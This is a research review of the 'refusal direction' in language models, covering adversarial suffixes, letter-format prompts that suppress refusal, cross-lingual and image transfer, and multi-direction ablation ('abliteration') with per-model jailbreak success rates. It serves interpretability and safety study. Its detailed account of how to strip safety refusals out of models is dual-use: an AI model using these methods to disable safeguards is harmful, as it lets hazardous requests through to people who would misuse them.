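The researchers also fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers. The models began to accept new harmful requests, yet the harm score for those requests barely changed. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* presents this as evidence that fine-tuning leaves the model's assessment of harm intact. But the paper's appendix reports a similar result for the refusal representation. If that also barely changed, fine-tuning probably acted on a later step, between the refusal signal and the words of the reply.

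### What an adversarial suffix does to the direction

The optimized strings in these tests are adversarial suffixes, gibberish-looking text added to the end of a request. Arditi and colleagues tested how one such suffix affects the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B. They took 128 harmful instructions on which the suffix bypassed refusal and ran each one alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The random suffix controlled for the effect of adding any text.

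At the last token of the prompt, the activations for harmful instructions had a high cosine similarity with the refusal direction. The similarity stayed high with the random suffix but fell to about the level of harmless instructions with the adversarial suffix. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction on harmful instructions also wrote much less along it with the adversarial suffix, and their attention moved from the instruction to the suffix. The adversarial suffix therefore appears to prevent the model from writing the direction by shifting these heads' attention away from the text that would normally trigger it.

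Arditi and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Zou and colleagues (2023), who found that a model's representation of harm survives such suffixes. The two findings conflict only if harm and refusal share a direction. If they have separate directions, a suffix can suppress refusal and leave the representation of harm in place. The high recognition rates for suffix jailbreaks in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 fit this explanation. However, the attention-head analysis covers only one suffix in one small model, so other suffixes may work differently.

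### When the model has to answer with a letter

An ordinary formatting instruction can also keep a model from refusing. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They asked each question both as an open question and with four options and an instruction to reply with a letter. Over repeated runs, Llama refused about 10% of the open questions and Qwen about 1%. In the multiple-choice form, both models almost always gave a letter, even for questions they usually refused when open. Llama's multiple-choice accuracy was about the same on questions it usually refused when open as on those it never refused.

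The instruction to give only a letter, not the options themselves, made Llama less likely to begin a refusal. On questions that Llama usually refused, the probability that its reply would begin with "I", its typical refusal opening, was about 0.5 when it saw the options without a formatting instruction and about 0.05 when the instruction was added. With a sentence saying only that the question was multiple choice, the probability was between 0.34 and 0.52. The effect held across three wordings, and whether the instruction came in the system prompt or in the user's message.

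A model that has to output one letter will give a low probability to "I", so this measure alone could reflect obedience to the format. Similarity to the refusal direction is a more direct measure. At layer 11 of Llama's 32, open questions that the model usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the direction. The same questions in multiple-choice form had about 0.035, close to the 0.03 of harmless prompts, while openly harmful prompts reached about 0.34. Removing the direction from the multiple-choice prompts hardly changed the probabilities of the letters, so the direction does not seem to carry information about the answer.

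Epifantsev and colleagues explain the effect as a race between two processes. They used the tuned lens, a small translator trained for each layer, to estimate which token the model would output if it stopped at that layer. In open questions, the refusal opening became steadily more likely from about layer 11. In multiple-choice questions, the correct letter became likely between layers 15 and 18, and the refusal opening never became more likely. When the researchers switched off the ten attention heads that contributed most to the letters, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of "I", the refusal opening, rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads from the same layers had little effect.

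But a race cannot be the whole explanation. The direction was already weak at layer 11, before the letter became likely, and the heads that the researchers switched off are in layers 24 to 31. A later layer cannot weaken the direction in an earlier one while the model processes the prompt. It seems more likely that the model responds to the required format early on and so never produces much of the refusal direction, while the later heads add a smaller effect.

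Much of the decision in Llama therefore happens in the first third of the network, before the model has written a word, and it depends on the kind of reply the prompt calls for as well as on the danger of the subject. Epifantsev and colleagues did not measure a separate harmfulness direction, so the model may or may not have represented the danger in both forms. In Qwen3-8B the formatting instruction had the same effect on behaviour, but the differences along the direction were small and switching off heads did not restore refusal, so the evidence for their account of the mechanism comes only from Llama.

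### Refusal before chat training

The direction may originate before post-training, the stage in which developers teach models to refuse. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a forum post from 2024, reports that base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while the corresponding chat models refused 90% and 3%. Chat training made refusal of harmful requests much more common, but the base models already distinguished between the two kinds of request.

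In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the base model also appeared to use the same direction as the chat model. A vector from the chat model's activations could induce or suppress refusal in the base model. This agrees with Arditi and colleagues' suggestion that fine-tuning mostly uses abilities a model already has.

The result is harder to interpret because these base models may have learned refusal from chatbot responses. By the time their developers collected the training text, the web contained many examples of ChatGPT declining requests. One commenter on the post objects that neither Gemma 2 nor Qwen 1.5 learned from unfiltered web text. Another points out that assistants commonly refuse harmful instructions, so a base model predicting an assistant's reply will sometimes predict a refusal.

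LLaMA 1 7B is a partial control because its training data predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The post found evidence against the idea that chat training merely strengthens an existing mechanism in this model. The contrast with newer models suggests that examples of refusing assistants in the pretraining data may matter, but LLaMA 1 differs from those models in many other ways. A base model with a refusal direction may therefore have learned when a certain kind of speaker, such as an AI assistant, declines requests, without having any general sense of what is harmful.

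### The same direction in other languages

Refusals in German, Thai and Chinese begin with different words, so testing across languages can help show whether the direction is tied to particular wording. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated the harmful and harmless prompts into 13 languages and tested models on 572 harmful requests in each. The unmodified models' compliance rates varied widely between languages. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of the requests in English, 3.5% in German, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. A reply counted as compliance if a classifier did not label it a refusal, so these figures can include answers that were of little use.

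Ablating the direction derived from English prompts greatly increased compliance in every language in which the models normally refused. Directions derived from German, Chinese and Thai prompts worked about as well, with compliance typically near or above 90%. Adding the English direction in Gemma 2 9B reduced compliance to zero in most languages, though in Yoruba it fell only from 58% to 28%. The direction therefore probably doesn't represent an English phrase such as "I cannot".

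Another experiment by Wang and colleagues comes close to isolating refusal from harm. They took the average activation on harmful prompts that a model accepted and subtracted the average on harmful prompts that it refused. Both groups are harmful, so the subtraction should remove most of the signal for harm. Adding the resulting vector to refused prompts made the model accept between 20% and 70% of them, and subtracting it from accepted prompts made the model refuse nearly all of them. The model may still have represented the accepted prompts as less dangerous, but the result fits the view that the activations at this point mainly reflect whether the model will refuse.

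The directions were roughly parallel across languages, which explains why they were interchangeable. Wang and colleagues attribute models' greater compliance in some languages to weaker separation between harmful and harmless prompts. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is higher when two groups are compact and far apart. In Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.50 for English and between 0.22 and 0.24 for German, Thai and Chinese. But Yoruba scored 0.32, higher than German, even though the model rarely refused in Yoruba and almost always did in German. The overall separation of the groups is evidently not enough to predict refusal.

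*Minionese* offers a more specific explanation. Ifebi and colleagues translated their matched pairs into 17 languages, grouped by how much training data exists for each. Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse about 8% of harmful requests in the group with the most data, which includes English, and over 70% in the two groups with the least. Yet a linear probe could usually tell harmful from harmless prompts even where the model complied. Its AUC was at least 0.85 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) in all but the group with the least data. The activations carried the distinction but did not extend far enough along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, however, the probe fell to near chance in the later layers, so the models seem to lose the distinction itself in those languages.

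The prompts in a matched pair differ only in the words that make one of them harmful, so the probe may have detected those words rather than a general concept of harm. Even so, *Minionese* is consistent with harm and refusal being separate, because a model can encode the difference between two requests without activating the direction that would make it refuse one of them.

Languages in which a model rarely refuses also help test what the difference-in-means direction contains, because harmful and harmless prompts in them still differ in subject and danger but hardly in whether the model refuses. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, extracted directions from Qwen2.5-14B using prompts in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Without any intervention, the model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and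 92% in Tajik.

The Belarusian direction behaved much like the English one. When Ivanova ablated it, compliance with English requests rose to 93%. The Bashkir direction left English compliance at 6%, and the Tajik one raised it to 33%. For languages with high compliance to begin with, she calculated how much of the remaining room for an increase the ablation used up:

$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

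where $c$ is the compliance rate. On this measure the Tajik direction had no effect on Tajik, and the Bashkir direction made the model refuse more in Bashkir.

Ivanova concludes that directions from languages with very little refusal do not reliably control refusal in any language, but the results are somewhat less uniform. The Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 72%, a $\Delta$ of about 0.63, so it must have contained a good part of whatever controls refusal there. The Bashkir direction was weak, as one would expect if danger and subject alone are not enough to produce an effective vector. But the model also separated harmful from harmless prompts poorly in both languages, with silhouette scores of 0.05 for Bashkir and 0.07 for Tajik, against 0.36 for English. It may have represented the meaning of these prompts less well, in which case the averages would contain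 little useful information.

Adding the English vector cut compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik, so the refusal mechanism does seem to be available in these languages. But the requests themselves rarely activated the direction.

### From text to images

Multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, are usually language models with an added component that converts images into token-like vectors. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) tested whether a refusal direction computed from text alone would make such models refuse unsafe images. They asked five models to caption safe and unsafe images and counted the replies that matched a list of refusal phrases.

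At first the method often failed because image prompts tended to have a large projection onto the direction regardless of what they showed, so strengthening the direction could make a model refuse harmless pictures too. D'Incà and colleagues corrected for this by measuring the average activation on randomly coloured images with no recognisable content and subtracting it from the activation on each real image. They then strengthened the direction only where the corrected projection was positive, at one layer in each model. The table gives the refusal rates before and after.

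| Model | Unsafe images, original | Unsafe images, steered | Safe images, original | Safe images, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% | 43.3% | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% | 68.1% | 0.1% | 7.3% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2% | 70.4% | 0.5% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% | 78.5% | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% | 51.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The correction mattered most for Molmo2. Without it, the steered model refused 97.1% of unsafe images and 99.2% of safe ones. Part of a projection onto the direction can therefore reflect the mere presence of an image, which the comparison between two sets of text prompts could not cancel out. A large projection does not by itself mean that a model has detected harm or is about to refuse.

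The method also transferred to video, though unevenly. On unsafe videos paired with innocuous-looking text, the refusal rate rose from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL 3.5. On MMMU, a general test of questions about images, four of the models kept their accuracy, while Qwen3.5 dropped from 50.8% to 38.2%. D'Incà and colleagues aimed to strengthen refusal and did not ablate the direction, so their results show that the direction can cause these models to refuse images, but not that the models' existing refusals depend on it.

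Across text, images and different languages, the direction behaves more like a signal to refuse than a measure of harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that models refuse for different reasons and in different styles, so the signal may not be uniform.

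## Is refusal one direction or several?

Arditi and colleagues found one refusal direction per model, but later studies have reported cones of up to five dimensions, sets of up to seven directions and separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal. Yet a 2026 study concludes that one dimension is enough to control refusals of harmful requests. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers count different things: the directions that each control refusal on their own, the dimensions that the model's representation of refusal occupies, or the directions one must remove to stop the model from refusing.

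The number of dimensions in a model's representation of refusal can differ from the number of directions that must be removed to stop it from refusing. Suppose a harmful prompt produces two signals in orthogonal directions, each with a strength of 3, and a hypothetical model refuses when they add up to more than 4. The representation has two dimensions, but removing either signal leaves a total of 3, so the model complies. If the model instead refuses at any total above 2, both signals must be removed.

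Many directions can also control refusal when the model relies on just one. Suppose refusal depends on the projection onto a unit vector $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, and an activation $\mathbf{x} = a\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ lies entirely along it. If a researcher ablates a different unit vector, at an angle $\theta$ to $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, the projection that remains is

$$\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top\mathbf{x}' = a\,(1 - \cos^2\theta)$$

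Ablating a direction that has a cosine of 0.7 with $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ removes about half of the projection onto $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$. If that is enough to stop the model from refusing, every direction at least this close to $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ will appear to control refusal.

### Cones of refusal directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues looked for directions that each control refusal. They started from a random direction and improved it by gradient descent, keeping the model's weights fixed, instead of averaging activations. They wanted a direction that made the model answer harmful requests when ablated, without changing its replies to harmless ones, and made it refuse harmless requests when added. In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, ablating the optimized direction worked about as well as ablating the difference-in-means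 direction, and subtracting it worked better on average.

They then extended the search from single directions to whole regions. A cone with $N$ dimensions contains every combination of $N$ basis vectors $\mathbf{b}_i$ in which no vector has a negative weight:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \mathbf{b}_i \;\Big|\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{\mathbf{0}\}$$

In two dimensions, the cone is the quarter of the plane between two arrows at right angles. It excludes the rest of the plane because that area includes the reverse of each arrow, and adding a reversed arrow could weaken refusal. The researchers optimized the basis vectors so that every direction in the cone would control refusal, then sampled 256 directions from each cone and ablated them one at a time.

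Researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, but as the number of dimensions rose, more of the directions sampled from the cones worked badly, especially in small models. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of adding dimensions levelled off at four. Larger Qwen2.5 models supported cones with more dimensions, perhaps because their residual streams have more room for separate directions. The residual stream has 5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter version and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one.

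A cone does not by itself show that a model has several refusal mechanisms. If an $N$-dimensional cone is centred on a single true direction $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, each edge has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{N}$ with it. Ablating an edge then removes $1/N$ of an activation along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, which is half in two dimensions and a fifth in five. Such a cone would work worst at its edges, and its performance would fall as dimensions were added. Wollschläger and colleagues found that performance fell with more dimensions and that the edges tended to fail first.

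Another of their experiments suggests that different directions work on somewhat different prompts. For each prompt, they tried several directions from the four-dimensional cone of Gemma 2 2B and kept the most successful one. They compared this with ablating one optimized direction and sampling several replies. Varying the direction produced more successes with few attempts, but the advantage disappeared with many attempts.

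### Why orthogonal directions may not be independent

The basis vectors of a cone are orthogonal, so ablating one leaves the projection onto the others unchanged at the point of the intervention. Later blocks, however, read the whole residual stream and process it nonlinearly, so removing one direction from their input may change how much they write along another. Orthogonal directions therefore may not act independently, although researchers often treat orthogonality as a sign that they do.

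Wollschläger and colleagues optimized a refusal direction to be orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers, so they proposed a stricter criterion than orthogonality, called representational independence. It requires that ablating either direction leave the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer.

Even under this criterion, they found several directions that suppressed refusal much better than random ones, though each additional direction tended to work less well. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together made the model comply more often, and removing four or more worked better than removing the difference-in-means direction alone. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain.

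This is good evidence that the difference-in-means direction does not capture everything that controls refusal. It is weaker evidence for separate mechanisms, because several partial estimates of one true direction would also work better together than alone. The researchers also optimized all the directions towards the same target replies, which they had generated with the help of the difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that this may have made fully distinct mechanisms harder to find.

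To check whether the model uses these extra directions on real prompts, Wollschläger and colleagues optimized adversarial suffixes to reduce one of them. The suffixes weakened it considerably, which shows that text alone can change its strength. They jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did.

The forum post *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell* reports two orthogonal directions related to two categories of harm, but acknowledges that it cannot yet prove that such components have different underlying causes.

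Even when removing a single direction is enough to undo a rise in jailbreaks, that direction may not be the difference-in-means direction. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) studied steering vectors for unrelated behaviours, such as power-seeking, that made models easier to jailbreak as a side effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, the vectors raised the average success rate of jailbreaks from 24.5% to 35.0%. Removing the difference-in-means direction from the vectors lowered the rate only to 33.6%, while removing a single direction learned for the purpose lowered it to 15.7%.

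### Removing several related directions

Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, argue that refusal is a manifold, a curved region of activation space that one straight line cannot describe. They approximated it with a self-organizing map, in this case a grid of 16 points placed among the activations for harmful prompts. During training, each activation pulls the nearest point towards itself and can pull that point's neighbours along. The points end up spread over the data, each near a local average.

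The researchers trained the map on 4,000 harmful prompts, then subtracted the average for harmless prompts from each of its 16 points to get 16 candidate directions. With a single point, this method approximates the ordinary difference-in-means. They then searched for the combination of two to seven directions whose removal made the model comply most often.

The table gives the percentage of HarmBench requests that each model carried out. The optimized direction comes from the method of Wollschläger and colleagues. Mistral-7B-RR was trained to resist jailbreaks.

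| Model | Nothing removed | Difference-in-means | One optimized direction | Two directions | Four directions | Seven directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.5 | 45.9 | 59.1 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.0 | 15.1 | 32.1 | 82.4 | 86.2 | 88.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 43.4 | 81.1 | 83.0 | 83.6 | 87.4 | 86.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 45.6 | 74.8 | 45.9 | 75.5 | 91.2 | 91.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 12.5 | 88.1 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 92.5 | 93.7 |
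| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.1 | 78.0 | 76.1 | 89.3 | 93.1 | 96.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2 | 38.9 | 91.8 | 93.1 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Mistral-7B-RR | 0.0 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 16.4 | 20.8 | 18.3 |

The benefit of using more directions varied by model. In Gemma 2 9B, the difference-in-means direction did badly, but one optimized direction did almost as well as two from the map. The difference-in-means was evidently a poor choice for this model, and a second direction was unnecessary. Llama-2 7B is the clearest case for several directions, since its success rate kept rising up to seven directions.

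The comparison also favours the combinations because Piras and colleagues chose them by trying up to 512 possibilities on validation prompts. They didn't run the same search for the best single point on the map, so part of the gain from using two directions instead of one may come from the search.

Some baselines also differ from earlier results. Piras and colleagues could not reproduce the 22.6% that Arditi and colleagues reported for the edited Llama-2 7B. For the unmodified Qwen 7B, they found 43.4%, while Arditi and colleagues reported 7.0%.

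The selected directions are fairly similar to one another and to the difference-in-means direction, so removing seven of them does not show that refusal has seven separate parts. In Llama-2 7B, removing seven directions reduced the distance between the harmful and harmless averages from 8.8 to 2.2, and the spread of the harmful prompts around their own average from 5.9 to 1.3.

This reduction in spread fits the manifold account, but the map describes the activations of harmful prompts, which Piras and colleagues use as a proxy for refusal because they cannot observe it directly. Harmful prompts also differ in subject, so a map with one point among requests about malware and another among requests about weapons could reflect the subjects, even if the model's refusal signal is the same for both.

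### Directions for eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) calculated a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. Some concerned safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others covered incomplete questions, requests the model was unable to fulfil, questions that treated it as a person, and harmless prompts it refused by mistake.

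In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for different categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to orthogonal. Directions from different samples of the same category almost always had similarities above 0.95, so sampling noise does not explain the differences between categories. Directions for harmful or inappropriate content generally resembled one another more than they resembled those for incomplete or impossible requests.

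If each direction is the sum of a shared part and an equally long part of its own, and all these parts are orthogonal, any two directions have a cosine of 0.5. The measured similarities are therefore consistent with a large shared part. But some of it may be unrelated to refusal, because the researchers subtracted averages over the same pool of harmless prompts for almost every category.

Joad and colleagues then added each direction while the model answered 200 test prompts, half of them harmful and half benign. They had chosen the prompts so that the unmodified models refused half of each group. With any of the 11 directions added, Gemma 2 refused between 92% and 100% of the harmful prompts and between 93% and 100% of the benign ones. Under weaker steering, refusals of harmful and benign prompts also generally rose together, although the directions for incomplete and impossible requests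 took effect somewhat more gradually. The researchers conclude that all these directions act as a single control. The near-100% rates are weak support for this, because differences between directions can't show up when the model refuses almost everything.

The directions did change the reason the model gave for refusing. Steering Gemma with the direction for questions that treat it as a person made it cite its nature or abilities in every refusal. With the direction for incomplete questions, it called the request unclear in 76% of refusals, even though the test requests were harmful and clear. The pattern was weaker in Llama-3 8B, where the direction for questions that treat the model as a person most often produced safety refusals.

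To explain both the common effect and the different styles, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to break an activation into a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each category, they selected the features that were active more often on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones. A small core of features recurred across the categories, and many others appeared in only one or a few. Steering with an average of ten selected features also increased refusal and over-refusal together, while random features had much weaker effects.

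Joad and colleagues report that ablating the safety direction largely eliminated safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30–50% of the incomplete, unanswerable, unsupported and person-like requests. They also ablated a single direction made from a mixture of prompts from all 11 categories, which reversed 87.1% of refusals in Qwen 7B, 69.5% in Llama-3 8B and 81.1% in Gemma 2 9B.

Geometry helps explain why the mixed direction worked better across categories. If 11 unit vectors have cosines of 0.5 with one another, ablating one of them removes 25% of the squared length of an activation lying along another. Ablating their average removes about 55% for an activation along any of them. One direction can therefore suppress many kinds of refusal even if each kind also has its own component.

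However, the figures for individual categories are hard to reconcile with the claim that ablating the safety direction eliminates safety refusals. On the same combined test, ablating the main safety direction reversed only 12.5% of refusals in Qwen, 14.1% in Llama and 1.8% in Gemma. In Gemma, 10 of the 11 directions each reversed 4% or fewer when ablated. The test covers several categories, which should lower the figures, but effects this small also fit poorly with the much stronger suppression that Arditi and colleagues found in other models.

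### Refusing because an instruction says so

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, define the number of dimensions by how well a researcher can control the behaviour. Let $S(k)$ be the success rate when steering with $k$ dimensions, counting only coherent replies. A behaviour has steering dimensionality $t$ if success rises, or at least does not fall, up to $t$ dimensions and hardly improves after that:

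$$S(k+1) \ge S(k) \;\text{ for } k < t, \qquad S(k) \approx S(t) \;\text{ for } k \ge t$$

This must hold both when adding the directions to cause refusal and when ablating them to suppress it. The researchers tested one, two, three and five dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B.

One direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, and ablating it suppressed refusals even when an instruction told the models to refuse harmful requests. Using more dimensions brought little improvement.

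The researchers found their directions in three ways, by clustering the differences between activations on harmful and harmless prompts and by two kinds of matrix decomposition. All three methods worked in Qwen, and only one, principal component analysis, failed in Llama. It probably failed because it subtracts the average difference before looking for directions, which removes the vector that Arditi and colleagues used.

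The second behaviour they studied, refusal in general contexts, was much harder to control. In these tests an instruction told the model to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fission and fusion. To find directions for this behaviour, the researchers compared refusals and helpful answers to the same harmless questions. Even with five dimensions, ablation did not work in Llama. In Qwen it affected refusal but also made many replies incoherent. The directions found using harmful requests did little to suppress this kind of refusal.

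Wang, Miehling and colleagues conclude that general refusal has a more complex geometry than refusal of harmful requests, but they also found the directions differently. They compared activations on the prompts for harmful requests, but at the end of completed replies for general refusal. A direction found at the end of a reply may reflect what the model has already written instead of what caused it to refuse. A model that declines a physics question because it was told to is also following an instruction, so suppressing this refusal may require interfering with its ability to follow instructions. That would help explain the incoherent replies.

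### Where the zero point lies

A model can have one refusal direction and still not treat a projection of zero as neutral. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes refusal as affine, meaning that it follows a linear function plus a constant. Ordinary ablation has no such constant, because it sets every projection to zero. One way to include a constant is to set the projection to its average on harmless prompts, whose average activation is $\boldsymbol{\nu}$:

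$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top(\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\nu})$$

In the earlier two-dimensional example, ordinary ablation moved both the harmful average $(4, 5)$ and the harmless average $(1, 1)$ to $(0.16, -0.12)$. The affine version moves the harmful average to $(1, 1)$ and leaves the harmless average there, so both end up at a point that is normal for the model.

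The difference is small when harmless prompts already have projections near zero, as Arditi and colleagues found for most of theirs. It can be large when the baseline is high, which D'Incà and colleagues had to correct for with image prompts. An affine edit adds a reference point but still changes activations along only one direction.

The difference-in-means between harmful and harmless prompts is always a single vector. Researchers studying the geometry of refusal can confuse it with the variation of harmful prompts around their own average, which the self-organizing map describes. That variation could have many dimensions even if refusal depended mainly on the difference between the two averages.

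### Why refusal might be concentrated in one direction

If refusal depends largely on one direction, the repetitive wording of refusals may be part of the reason. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studies how the first word of a refusal affects what a model learns. For an example $i$ whose refusal starts with token $r_i$, the gradient of the training error with respect to the last-layer activation is

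$$\mathbf{g}_i = -\mathbf{w}_{r_i} + W\mathbf{p}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_{r_i}$ is the vector the model uses to score that token, and $W\mathbf{p}_i$ is the average of all token vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. Training moves activations against the gradient and so towards $\mathbf{w}_{r_i}$. If every refusal starts with "I", every example pushes the activations towards the same vector.

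Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank of a matrix $M$ that has one row per example:

$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\lVert M \rVert_F^2}{\lVert M \rVert_2^2}$$

The stable rank is the sum of the squares of all the matrix's entries, divided by the part of that sum that lies along the strongest direction. It is 1 if all the rows lie along one line, and 4 if they are spread evenly over four orthogonal directions. For a matrix that records only the first token of each refusal, it equals 1 divided by the share of the most common token. The stable rank is therefore 4 if four first tokens are equally common, and 2 if one token starts half the refusals, however varied the rest are.

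The link between varied openings and the activations inside the model needs testing, because the prediction term and earlier layers can distort the pattern. Labunets tested it in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 chat model, both without changing the model's weights and by fine-tuning it on synthetic refusals. When the openings were more varied, stable ranks were higher and ablating the difference-in-means direction removed less of the refusal. The changes predicted from the gradients also partly matched the model's existing refusal directions.

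The experiments cover one small model. The first words of refusals are also unlikely to be the full explanation, because the direction found using English prompts also controls refusals in other languages.

### When matching the topics fails

All these comparisons depend on which harmless prompts the researcher uses as a baseline. Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, expected that matching the topics of the harmless and harmful prompts would isolate refusal better. For example, he compared harmful requests about hacking with harmless ones about network administration and defensive security.

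The matched prompts did not produce a working direction. Petrov tested Qwen 3.5 2B on ten harmful requests, all of which the original model refused. Editing any one of six layers eliminated all ten refusals when the directions came from unmatched prompts. With matched prompts, no edit eliminated more than one refusal, and making the directions orthogonal did not help. Both versions removed a group of directions based on different categories of harm, so the experiment compares ways to find refusal directions and does not show how many a model needs.

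Petrov argues that matching cancels the large difference in topic and leaves a refusal signal too small to have an effect. This is doubtful for standard directional ablation, which first scales the direction to length one, so the size of the original difference doesn't matter. A small difference could still give a less accurate direction, because random variation between prompts makes up more of it. Harmless questions about security may also partly activate the refusal direction, in which case the subtraction would cancel some of the refusal signal along with the topic.

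Petrov also compared the extracted directions with activation differences between refused and answered prompts on the same topic. The average similarity was 60.2% for the orthogonalized matched directions and 68.9% for the unmatched ones. This modest gap does not obviously explain why the unmatched directions succeeded completely and the matched ones failed completely, so the problem may be how the editing method applied the matched directions. The result comes from one small model with an unusual architecture, since about three quarters of its layers use a simplified form of attention. It shows that a seemingly cleaner comparison can fail, but not that a refusal direction needs information about the topic.

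### Which results conflict

The finding that one dimension is enough to control refusals of harmful requests is compatible with cones, because a model can have many directions that each work even if removing only one is enough. Wang, Miehling and colleagues themselves found that several different directions gave comparable control.

Piras and colleagues also criticise Wollschläger and colleagues for requiring orthogonal directions, since useful directions may be close together. But any set of directions spans a subspace that has an orthogonal basis, and removing the whole subspace has the same effect whichever basis is used. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about how to search for directions. The higher success rates that Piras and colleagues found don't show which search method is better, because they compared removing several directions together with removing one optimized direction.

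The success of the mixed direction in Joad and colleagues is also consistent with the failure of five dimensions in general contexts. The mixed direction acted on refusals the models had learned to give to certain kinds of request, whereas the general refusals were responses to an explicit order.

The results for Llama 3 are harder to reconcile. Arditi and colleagues nearly eliminated its stock refusals by removing one direction, and Wang, Miehling and colleagues found one direction sufficient in the closely related Llama 3.1. But when Piras and colleagues removed the difference-in-means direction from Llama 3, it carried out only 15.1% of harmful requests. Their stricter test, which counts only replies that carry out the request, may explain part of the gap. However, removing two directions raised the figure to 82.4% on the same test, so removing the single direction had left some refusals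 that a better choice of one or more directions could remove. To find out whether Llama 3 needs a second direction or just a better first one, researchers would have to search equally hard for the best single direction and the best pair, then compare them on the same requests.

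## How completely does removal work, and do newer models resist it?

Residual refusal is the share of harmful prompts that a model still refuses after an edit. It depends on the model, the edit, and how researchers decide whether a reply is a refusal.

### How researchers count refusals

Keyword matching, the phrase search behind Arditi and colleagues' refusal score, takes the least computation, but it can undercount or overcount refusals. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, hand-labelled one model's replies to 50 harmful requests and found that keyword matching recognised all the non-refusals but only 36% of the refusals. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, found that it tended to overcount refusals because it flagged stock disclaimers in replies that did answer the question.

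A judge model, which reads the prompt and reply before labelling the reply, can do better than keyword matching. A version of Llama Guard matched 86% of the labels from Yang and colleagues, against 68% for keyword matching. Agnihotri and colleagues compared several judges with two people, who labelled the replies of 20 models to ten prompts. ChatGPT-5's counts correlated with the human counts at about 0.98, and keyword counts at about 0.75. Smaller judge models were weaker or inconsistent, and one correlated negatively with the human counts.

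A reply that is not a refusal may still give no harmful help. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, checked for this by applying the HarmBench classifier to replies from 32 edited models. The classifier rated as harmful 75.1% of the replies that a judge model did not label as refusals.

Harmful replies can also be of poor quality. Young cites a study by David and Gervais in which removing one direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but improved the model's score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50.

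### Older and newer releases

The developer of a removal method called arbitrary-rank ablation reports that it works well on the latest models, where edits based on a refusal direction often fail. Young tested this claim on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release. The models in four of the pairs have 22 to 32 billion parameters and come from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral Small families. In these pairs, the newer model came out 9 to 23 months after the older one. The fifth pair consists of two smaller Qwen models.

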